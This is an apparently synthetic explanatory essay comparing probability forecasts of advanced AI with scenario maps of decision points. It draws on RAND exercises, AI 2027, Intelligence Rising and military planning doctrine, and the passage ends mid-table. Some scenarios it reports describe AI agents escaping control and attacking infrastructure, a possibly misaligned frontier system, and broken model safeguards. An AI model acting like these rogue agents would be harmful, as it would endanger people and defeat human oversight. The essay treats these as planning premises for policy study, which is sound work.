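# Forecasting Advanced AI by Mapping Decision Points Instead of Assigning Probabilities

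## How does a map of decision points differ from a probability?

Forecasting advanced AI means working out when AI systems will reach certain abilities and what will follow. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. It reviews the usual forecasting methods, which are expert surveys, prediction markets, and models that project the growth of computing power. These methods normally produce a date or a percentage. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. By early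 2026, prediction markets and computing-based models centred on the 2030s, and some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

Other researchers describe how advanced AI could develop. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios for its arrival, including one in which capabilities level off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants in a simulated national security meeting respond to an AI crisis that is also a step towards a transformed world.

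Scenario planning and probability forecasting are both older than AI. In the early Cold War, the RAND physicist Herman Kahn wrote imagined histories of nuclear war because there was no record of such wars from which to calculate odds. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces scenario planning back to that work. Henry Kissinger, by contrast, described policymaking in 1973 as a series of complicated bets about the future and asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds", according to Lawfare.

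### Terms and scores

A *point probability* is a single number for how likely a defined event is, such as "20% by 2030". The event must be defined precisely. Scoblic and Tetlock check this with the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

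An old dam above a town can illustrate the parts of a map. A *scenario* is a described, internally consistent way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. In one scenario the dam holds for another decade, and in another a storm breaks it and the town floods. A *branch point* is a moment from which the future could plausibly go more than one way, with lasting differences. Whether a record storm arrives is a branch point that nobody gets to decide. A *decision point* is a branch point that an identifiable actor can settle by a choice, up to some latest useful time. Whether to rebuild the spillway is a decision point for the ministry that owns the dam. The *lead time* is the time an action needs between the decision to take it and its effect. If rebuilding takes three years, a ministry that wants the town safe by 2031 has to decide by 2028.

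Engineers can measure how much water seeps through the dam. Rising seepage is a *signpost*, an observable event or measurement that helps show which scenario is unfolding. Intelligence analysts call this an "indicator". If the ministry decides in advance to lower the reservoir once seepage reaches 50 litres a minute, that level is a *trigger*, because it ties a signpost to a particular action or review. Sarma and colleagues propose a trigger for AI: if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off.

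A map can also include numbers. A *conditional forecast* is a probability given that some other event does or does not happen, such as the chance that the dam fails if the ministry rebuilds the spillway. The *value of information* of a question is how much someone can expect the answer to change a forecast or improve a choice. A seepage test has a high value of information if a bad result would make the ministry rebuild, and none if the ministry would rebuild anyway.

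Probabilities can be scored once the outcomes are known. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the squares over many questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. A single forecast proves very little, since a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and neither result shows that 20% was wrong. Over a few hundred questions, though, anyone can check whether the events a forecaster put at 20% happened about one time in five.

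No scoring rule like those used for probabilities exists for a map of decision points. Suppose somebody drew a map with four branch points in 2022. Two came up, two never did, and the biggest turn of the period was missing from the map. To grade this map, a judge first needs a *reference list* of the branch points judged, after the event, to have mattered. The list should probably include *near misses*, where lasting change was possible but did not happen, and these leave few traces. There is also no automatic penalty for listing too many branch points, so a map with two hundred could include most of the important ones and still be useless to a minister who has time to think about three.

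### Two ministries, one forecast

Suppose one ministry is worried about a volcano and another owns a dam. An excellent team of forecasters tells each of them that the chance of disaster in the next ten years is 20%, and either disaster would cost 100 million.

The volcano ministry faces a 20% chance whatever it does. The dam ministry faces a 35% chance if it waits and 5% if it acts, and the forecasters think it equally likely to do either. Half of 35% plus half of 5% is 20%, so both ministries receive the same forecast. The forecasts are also equally good by the usual measure, the Brier score, which has an expected value of 0.16 in both cases, even over thousands of volcanoes and dams. Neither the forecasts nor the scores reveal that only the dam ministry has a decision point.

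The dam ministry can lose money this way. Suppose the repair costs 25 million. A minister who sees only "20%" will calculate an expected loss of 20 million and conclude that the repair is too expensive, even if it removed the danger completely. With the two conditional forecasts, the minister would find that repairing is cheaper. Waiting has an expected cost of 35 million, while repairing has an expected cost of 30 million, which is 25 million for the work plus 5 million in remaining risk.

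The 20% also depends on a guess about what the ministry itself will do. If the forecasters came to believe that the ministry was 90% likely to wait, they would have to raise the figure to 32%, even though nothing about the dam had changed.

The volcano ministry needs only the probability. It cannot control whether the mountain erupts, but it can build shelters, and if shelters would halve the damage, they are worth up to 10 million (a fifth of 50 million). A map of decision points would not improve this calculation.

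The 35% and the 5% have to describe the effect of the choice, which an ordinary conditional forecast need not do. If the governments that repair their dams also hire good engineers, repaired dams will fail less often in the records even if the repairs achieved nothing. A forecaster who takes conditional probabilities from those records could score very well and still mislead the minister about what a repair would do.

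### The case for maps and the case for numbers

Writing about AGI, Sarma and colleagues write that someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They think this is part of why officials have made so little use of forecasts. They add that nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because it has not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a given benchmark score by a given year, may not be well calibrated on a vague and distant one like when AGI will arrive.

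Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, and Sarma and colleagues want AI planning to work the same way.

The first argument is correct, as the dam example shows, but it only counts against *unconditional* numbers. The report suggests asking how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, and the answers to those questions can be probabilities. The second argument supports maps less than it seems to. Nobody has a track record of mapping the path to AGI either, and the branches are harder to check than the date because only one of them happens. A ministry that repairs its dam never finds out whether 35% was right. The lack of a track record is still a reason to be cautious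 about specific AGI dates.

The report rates trends in computing power and capital investment as robust signals and treats the general move towards earlier dates as informative. It first recommends concrete triggers but later warns against "trip wires", because AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated hard benchmarks without much change in policy. The report is a synthesis of other people's work, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, so its case for structuring scenarios rests on reasoning and an analogy with defence planning.

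Forecasters have a serious objection to mapping possible futures without assigning probabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock take four scenarios that RAND wrote about China in thirty years' time, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. Something close to one of them is bound to happen, so without probabilities the set cannot be wrong. It also gives officials no reason to prepare for one scenario before another, which matters because preparation costs money. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, and argue that a government that tried to meet every imaginable threat could do little else. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) says odds let leaders "prioritize their preparations".

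Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, but often more convincing. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of a reader who thinks a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

The best argument for probabilities, though, is that they let people find out they were wrong. Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts found that events they had called certain happened only 80% of the time, which he could measure because the experts had committed to figures. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment between 2021 and 2023 in which AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters gave odds on AI benchmark results, and both groups badly underestimated progress. By the second year the AI experts' calibration had improved, while the generalists were still guessing too low. Neither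 group could have measured its error from a set of scenarios with no odds attached.

Scenario planners concede part of this. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) defends the method as a way to prepare without trying to predict, but it also reports work by Smit and Moraitis finding that scenarios often lack the numerical detail a manager needs to set a bid or time an investment. Vipul Naik's older reply to the charge that a scenario set cannot be wrong still holds up fairly well. In *Claim* (2014), Naik argued that a number is not rigorous just because it is a number, and that an expert who answers a timeline survey off the cuff produces false precision. Naik wanted scenarios with signposts, in steps of ten to fifteen years, so that people could see which way things were going before the end of the century.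 Such a map would be wrong if the signposts for one future appeared and a different future followed.

Signposts do not solve the problem of what to prepare for first. "Plausible and consequential" is a weak standard that many AI scenarios meet. Sarma and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty when they note that planners can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to catastrophic possibilities.

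Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years out, and that an event's probability is a poor guide to how much it matters. They conclude that scenarios give too wide a view and forecasts too narrow a view. They want to combine the two, as do Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*.

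### Deep uncertainty

Some people doubt that the two can be combined. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) replies to six commentaries on their article. Several of the commentators were sceptical because they thought risk can be quantified but uncertainty perhaps cannot.

Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Eruptions of a volcano with a long geological record are uncertain, but geologists can agree on roughly how to turn the record into odds. There seems to be no such agreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions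 about timelines and risk. They also report that changing how a survey frames the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

One school holds that a person can always state a subjective probability and test how much the conclusion depends on it. Another, which often borrows its language from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 book on risk and uncertainty, holds that sometimes there is no probability to state. *Deep Uncertainty*, a page on the Experts in Uncertainty website, sets out both positions. The first school has a good reply to planners who think they have avoided probabilities. A planner who picks the policy that does best on average over five scenarios has in effect given each a 20% chance, and if a colleague adds a sixth scenario, a disaster, the implied chance of disaster goes up. Course notes also titled *Deep Uncertainty* make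 the general point that combining results across scenarios is equivalent to choosing a probability distribution. A planner can look only at the worst case instead, but then the decision depends largely on which worst case someone chose.

Part of the dispute disappears once we see that "How likely is it?" and "What could we change, and by when?" are different questions. The volcano ministry needs an answer to the first, and the dam ministry needs an answer to the second. The dispute becomes real when answering the second question requires numbers that nobody can agree on. Suppose some dam engineers say that repair would cut the risk from 25% to 10%, and others say from 60% to 5%. If the repair costs 10 million, both camps should support it without having to settle who is right, since even the smaller cut is worth 15 million. If it costs 25 million, the first camp should oppose it and the second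 should support it, and leaving the probabilities off the map would only hide their disagreement.

Sarma and colleagues say that technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, but that aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. Anyone deciding on those requirements therefore needs some view of how likely short timelines are.

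## How are the branch points of an uncertain future found?

Planners have to identify branch points before a minister can weigh the odds at them. They mostly use one of four methods. Some put the two biggest uncertainties on the axes of a grid, and some list many uncertainties and rule out the combinations that make no sense. Others write out one future in detail, or give a group of players a crisis and watch what they choose. Each method fairly predictably misses certain kinds of branch point, so the choice of method matters.

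### Crossing two uncertainties

The grid grew out of work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack ran the scenario team in the early 1970s. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) recount in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that the Shell approach derives from Herman Kahn's, and that the company came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. One company's success in one crisis is weak evidence of how often the method works. Wack's two 1985 articles helped popularize scenarios in business.

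Wack separated what was already certain from what was still open. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood further down is certain, though it is still days away, and it belongs in every scenario. Consultants such as Peter Schwartz later popularised a four-box version, which goes roughly like this:

1. Fix a question and a date, such as how a European government should prepare for AI by 2030.
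2. List the driving forces, such as the supply of chips, the cost of training, public opinion and relations between the United States and China.
3. Score each force for how much it matters and how uncertain it is.
4. Put the important but fairly certain forces into every scenario.
5. Take the two forces that score highest on both counts, and choose two plausible extremes for each.
6. Write a story for each of the four corners, and mark the moments at which the stories part.

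Further improvement in AI is probably already determined. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British Government Office for Science wrote for policymakers, even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than today's.

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, places the five scenarios of Özcan and colleagues on a grid. One axis runs from gradual progress to rapid progress driven by automated AI research, and the other runs from many competing developers to a single dominant one. The Plateau scenario combines gradual progress with many developers.

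The Plateau has two endings. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, trains a model with five times the computing power of any public one. In the first ending the gains are modest, investors pull out, and by 2029 AI is a useful, ordinary tool. In the second the model works. A rival releases a similar one for anyone to download, researchers break its safeguards in December 2027, and ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics networks and town halls. The endings differ in the result of one training run and the strength of one set of safeguards, neither of which is an axis of the grid.

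Özcan and colleagues built the scenarios another way and offer the axes only as an approximate guide, so this isn't a fault in the centre's work. But a planner who started from those two axes would have had no reason to distinguish the two endings. If ten two-way uncertainties matter, a grid built on two of them leaves 256 possible futures in each corner.

A grid with two axes can show how one uncertainty changes the answer to another. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, combines three timelines for AGI (about five years, about twenty years, or no time soon) with three views of how hard it will be to make AI safe. Someone who believes that safety is easy might prefer AGI in five years because the benefits come sooner, even though later looks better when timing is considered alone. A third factor could reverse that preference again, and the grid would not show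 it.

### Striking out combinations

*Morphological analysis* handles more factors. The planner chooses parameters, lists the values each can take, forms every combination and drops those whose values contradict each other. Convergence Analysis puts the limit of unaided reasoning at about four to six parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, which would take 113 days of nonstop work to review at one second each.

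A team can avoid examining every future by judging which pairs of values can occur together. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the team has 1,125 judgements to make. Each combination it judges impossible, rightly or wrongly, removes 390,625 futures. For example, if the team agrees that AI cannot take over AI research while the supply of chips collapses, it can skip every future that contains both.

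Teams have applied the method at very different scales. According to Convergence Analysis, Hua and Belfield studied European competition law with five parameters, found 486 combinations, and resorted to considering the parameters almost entirely one at a time. Kilian and colleagues, who had more than 15 million combinations, asked experts to forecast each parameter and used a computer to find clusters, which became four scenarios. Convergence Analysis warns that such scenarios are only as good as the forecasts behind them. The British government's first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, began with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, and experts voted on the combinations left after others were eliminated.

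| Team | Parameters | Possible combinations | What the team kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 486 | parameters taken singly |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 4 scenarios |
| Government Office for Science, first set | 5 | 32 | 13, then 5 by vote |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | about 10, then 5 with two endings each |

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters that could change big decisions about AI, though its published lists add up to 22. It then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The nine include whether AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold, whether a method exists for keeping very capable systems to their developers' goals, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including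 the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

Treating each parameter as a yes or a no gives 512 combinations. The team describes four exclusions, which together would leave 210:

- It judged an arms race between the United States and China unrealistic unless AI can automate AI research.
- It set aside futures with neither automated research nor a method for keeping very capable AI aligned, because misalignment matters less when AI is weaker.
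- It left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. The team says that this was not because they are unlikely. It wanted to concentrate on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable.
- It ruled out a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone, alongside an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement.

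The last rule makes sense if the leading company is American. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead, the leading American company would also count as less than a year ahead of China, because it would be behind. Read literally, the rule removes the future in which China has a large lead. Probably nobody intended that, and the mistake is easy to make when one line in a table removes dozens of futures.

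The team then grouped what was left into clusters. If changing one more parameter in a cluster would not change what a policymaker faced, the team merged that variation into another scenario. This produced about ten narratives, which the team showed to 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

Some of the forks in the final set came from outside the 512 combinations. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, so the arms race scenario now has both endings. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released strong models, the team rewrote one ending of its take-off scenario to include more developers in more countries.

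Özcan and colleagues say their analysis identifies key decision points, and they name gaps in international coordination, emerging safety risks and concentrated control over AI as themes. The dated choices are in the scenarios, which the team wrote year by year. Several scenarios share the same opening until an event splits them.

In the Plateau's second ending, for example, one decision-maker is the company that releases its model in late 2027. Governments are another. Civil society groups ask them to regulate, but they decline, partly because free models help public services. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models above a certain size, but the dangerous versions have already spread. The governments' last useful decision point was therefore before the release.

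Morphological analysis is good at turning up combinations that nobody would have thought of, but it is poor at finding decisions because a table of yes and no values contains no actors or dates. The centre made this worse by requiring independent parameters. It set aside ten factors as too far "upstream", including the 2024 American presidential election, whether AI companies could protect their models from thieves, and whether a company that crossed its own safety threshold unprepared would really stop. These are already close to decision points, since somebody chooses and, in one case, there is a date. A Chinese move against Taiwan was on the same list, but it came back when the team wrote the stories, where one arms race ending depends on an invasion.

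### Writing one future in detail

A single story has dates and actors from the start. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail a race to build superintelligent AI. Its writers wrote the period from the present to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They threw out the whole story and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

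AI 2027 says it was not written with a particular ending in mind. Its writers first finished an ending in which the race continues, then wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The main fork in the story is therefore a place where things could plausibly turn out better. That is a good reason to put a fork there, but it doesn't show that this was the most important choice along the way.

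*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project on 28 October 2025, uses scenario writing to test policies. Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo challenge anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. Some proposals turn out to be appeals to good values without substance, and others rely on a bad analogy. For example, retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but they help less if AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for.

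"Beat China to AGI" does badly on the test. If the United States reaches AGI a year before China, it could use the year to sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to Beijing, press the United Nations for a ban, or just enjoy the economic growth. These futures are very different, and the slogan leaves out the choice between them.

The best example comes from the project's staff, who were writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI systems outdo the best human programmers. They noticed that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and their policy priorities changed. They had found a decision point with a long lead time by starting from a later one that depended on it. A grid or a table of combinations would be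 unlikely to reveal this, because the problem only appears when somebody has to put events in order.

Turner and Kokotajlo also apply the test to liability, the rule that AI companies must pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, a company fears that its best system is misaligned while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. They argue that a liability law would do little at that moment. They accept that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reasonably call this the wrong story. For modest policies, they suggest looking for a story in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to change the default future to reach it.

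Passing the test is a minimum requirement, just as a client should ask a builder for a blueprint but not award the contract on that alone. Stories also don't show which details matter most, and they take time to read. Writers may grow more confident while remaining confused about whatever they skipped. Turner and Kokotajlo think the biggest risk is relying too much on one story, because people rate events that are easy to imagine as more likely. Yet a story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full.

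The bias towards the vivid also affects which forks writers notice. They are more likely to pick an emergency meeting at an AI company than a standards committee that fails to finish a document for three years, even if the committee's delay matters more. Asking about actors' interests can also miss forks. One reader objected that this question fails for leaders who act from ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that actors sometimes misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, but want the writer to explain why. That is sensible for testing a policy, but a writer who does this will still tend to miss forks that depend on one person's temper.

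Writers can also choose a future because others have neglected it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, published two stories for this reason. One is about powerful AI tools with little ability to act on their own, and the other is about decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. Both came out of expert interviews, and the forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions about their milestones, so at least some parts of the stories could be proved wrong. Two stories cover very few of the possible futures, but they correct for most writers' tendency to choose the same plots.

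### Letting players choose

Military planners have long tested their plans by playing them out. In course-of-action gaming, a staff works through one plan as a sequence of its own action, the enemy's reaction and its own counteraction, and notes where the commander would have to make a decision. Having another person play the enemy is important because a planner working alone tends to choose enemy moves that suit the plan.

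Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three sizes of game. In a decision game, players answer questions about a prompt for an hour or two, and their answers usually have no effect on what follows. A tabletop exercise takes longer, and a facilitator normally decides what the players' actions achieve. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI. In its "Day After" exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these exercises. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second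 turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

The players' advice depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Tracing an attack quickly therefore has a high value of information. The players also thought some steps were worth taking in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

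In other exercises in the series, players' choices depended on other judgements. In a scenario that Predd and colleagues ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government help. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough to cut short normal government procedure. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China.

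*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about a virus that somebody designed with AI and released by accident. One division was over whether to restrict AI models or go after the specific groups that might misuse them.

The exercises are good at showing which belief a choice depends on, but their design limits them in two ways. All the players act as American officials, so they only hear about the decisions of Chinese leaders and AI companies as news. The scenario is also written in advance, so the second turn is the same whatever the players did in the first. Because the players never see what their choices lead to, the exercises are closer to decision games than to wargames. The players also varied a good deal. In one of the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, nine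 of the twelve were junior analysts.

*Intelligence Rising* gives the players more power. In this tabletop game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to spend its research effort and takes two other actions of any kind, which it may keep secret. A facilitator resolves all the teams' choices together, sometimes with dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, three of whom designed and ran the game, review 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024.

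Some branch points recurred across sessions. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, companies usually sided with their home governments, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying. Taiwan came up repeatedly but did not decide the outcome. Sessions tended to go better when players paused before reaching AGI or agreed to leave each other's political systems alone.

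In game after game, someone stole an AI model or the secrets behind it. Players who had neglected security often learned late that their earlier work might have been wasted. Like the verification technology in the AI Futures Project's story, security required a decision long before it was needed, and players tended to notice this too late.

The game also missed some big branch points. The company seats went to established firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and start-ups could appear only as outside shocks, so no player could make a start-up's choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups went on to lead the most innovative work, and that the game could not easily model OpenAI's growing role or the rise of companies that give their models away.

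The players also shape the results. About half of the sessions were in the United Kingdom, and five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The teams that played China usually took safety at least as seriously as the American teams, but their members were mostly Europeans and Americans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other. Players also resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to dominate the future, which the facilitators suspect is a blind spot. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so the list of recurring forks depends largely on the memories of three people who built the game.

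### Official scenarios from 2025 and 2026

Britain's Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels use similar methods to build their scenarios, but they disagree about what counts as a branch point. Two of the six uncertainties in the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios are how widely people adopt AI and how many workers it displaces. The Centre for Future Generations considered both as candidates but dropped them because it judged that they follow from other factors.

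The British choice looks safer. The office notes that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, costs or public distrust hold it back, although its scenarios generally assume that adoption rises with capability. A list of independent causes also differs from a list of a labour ministry's concerns.

The British set deliberately leaves out the British government's own choices. The office wants departments to test policies against the scenarios, which works only if the scenarios don't already contain a policy. This is a reasonable design for a test, but readers have to add their own decision points. Neither the office nor the centre gives likelihoods.

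The new British set also built on earlier work. The office reviewed the uncertainties it had chosen in 2023, decided that they still held, split one in two and rearranged a few parts. It rewrote all the scenarios and added a more hopeful one for balance. In the first round, experts had voted for the combinations they found most diverse and informative, which favors contrast. A branch point whose two outcomes look fairly similar could easily lose such a vote and still matter a great deal to one department.

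RAND describes eight scenarios for AGI and world power, which differ partly in whether development is centralised or decentralised. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States, and in "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI. That scenario depends on an accident and on how governments respond to it, and asking who develops AGI would not have suggested either.

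Governments have also started taking part in scenario exercises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office held with the think tank in spring 2025. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on "Day After" sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played members of a cabinet. Holding the exercise in Europe should bring out choices that American players would not see, such as what a government can do in an AI crisis when the companies involved are abroad.

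Several of these maps may share a fork partly because the same people helped to draw many of them. The 20 experts whom the Centre for Future Generations consulted include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a researcher from RAND, and the head of the CIGI programme behind the Canadian exercise. The centre also took early cues from a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and used estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its projections of computing power. Rivalry between the United States and China appears in almost all of this work. It may well deserve its place, but because the maps are not independent, agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than four separate findings would be.

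## How does a plan settle when a choice must be made?

Planners set the deadline for a choice by counting back from when the response must be in place. Armies have long planned this way, because a commander who waits to see which road the enemy takes usually finds out too late to block it.

### Decision points in military plans

Suppose a brigade has to hold a bridge. The enemy's tank reserve is somewhere to the north and drives at 20 kilometres an hour. The brigade's blocking force needs 90 minutes to reach the bridge, so the commander has to send it while the tanks are still at least 30 kilometres away. A scout's report takes 15 minutes to arrive, so the scouts have to watch a road junction 35 kilometres out. If the road is dry and the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, the order has to go out when they are 45 kilometres away, and the scouts need a post at least 52.5 kilometres out.

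American military doctrine names each part of this. The *decision point* is the place and time at which the commander expects to make a key decision about a course of action, here when the tanks come within 30 kilometres. The junction is a *named area of interest*, which scouts or sensors watch for one particular activity. Whether the tanks have passed it is one of the commander's *critical information requirements*, the short list of facts the commander needs to decide. Staff officers also note the latest time at which each fact is still useful. Even an accurate report that the tanks are ten kilometres from the bridge comes too late to help.

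Sending the blocking force is a *branch*, an alternative that planners prepare in case events depart from the main plan. A *sequel* is the operation that comes next, and it depends on how the current one ends. If the brigade holds the bridge, it might counterattack, and if it loses the bridge, it will have to fall back to the next river.

The staff put all this on a *decision support template*, a map that shows the decision points, the watched areas and how far each side could have moved by a given time. According to Marine Corps University's *5-29 Decision Spt Tools*, an accompanying table called the decision support matrix lists where and when the commander must decide whether to take a particular action. It links each decision to the watched areas, the units watching them and the possible responses.

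US Army staff officers find decision points mainly by war-gaming each plan. Their reference guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), has a sample table with a row for the enemy's decision points as well as their own. A map of AI decisions could include a similar row, since American officials would want to know what choices Chinese leaders face and when they have to make them.

The guide also recommends spending a third of the available time on the main plan and two thirds on branches and sequels, because no battle goes according to plan. By the guide's estimates, a moderately trained staff needs two and a half to three hours to play a single plan through four turns, so it has time to examine only a few forks properly. Small Wars Journal's *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* suggests that commanders ask each junior leader to name three decisions they will have to make during an operation.

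The same article stresses that a decision point marks that the commander has to make a decision, and where and when it would have the most effect, but does not dictate the choice. In an army, everybody also knows who the commander is, an advantage that AI planners mostly lack.

### Assumptions that hold up a plan

An army knows roughly how fast a tank drives, but a government preparing for AI may not even know what to watch. RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when it was no longer clear what the army was preparing for.

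Planners list the assumptions in an existing plan and keep those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would need major changes if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. For each one, they choose signposts that would warn of failure. They then look for *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

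Suppose a health ministry lets hospitals put off security upgrades because it assumes that only a few companies have AI models able to break into hospital networks, and that these companies keep criminals from using them. The assumption is load-bearing because, if it were false, the hospitals would need the upgrades immediately. It is also vulnerable because a company could publish such a model for anyone to download, as happens in one of the Plateau endings by Özcan and colleagues. The ministry could shape events by pressing for rules on the release of these models, and could hedge by upgrading the largest hospitals first.

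If the upgrades take two years and the best signpost gives six months' warning, a ministry that waits for the signpost leaves its hospitals exposed for eighteen months. The ministry therefore has to start some of the upgrades now or find a quicker hedge. A plan can list every signpost correctly and still fail because the response takes longer than the warning allows.

The method depends on planners noticing their own assumptions, which is hardest when they all share them. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022), RAND researcher Steven Popper describes how planning teams under pressure to deliver resist late doubts and read unclear evidence as a sign that their plan is working. Doubts also get lost because junior staff know how shaky a piece of intelligence is, but their superiors receive only a summary. Popper thinks that putting a probability on the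 uncertainty may also hide these doubts.

### Choosing without agreed odds

*Robust decision making*, which Popper and other RAND researchers developed, is a way to choose a plan when people can't agree on the odds. Analysts use a computer to test each option against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which an option does badly, change the option to cope with them, and test it again.

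Popper favors this approach because he thinks prediction breaks down when people need it most, which is when there are many possible actions, the system is complex, and the uncertainties are hard to express as probabilities. Analysts tend to respond by adding detail. Someone modeling Ukrainian farm output, for example, might separate wheat, rye and buckwheat, believing this makes the forecast more accurate.

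The table below gives a small example with invented figures. A city has three ways to deal with a rising sea, and each cell gives the total cost in millions, including flood damage.

| Option | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new barrier now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 150 | 400 | 300 |
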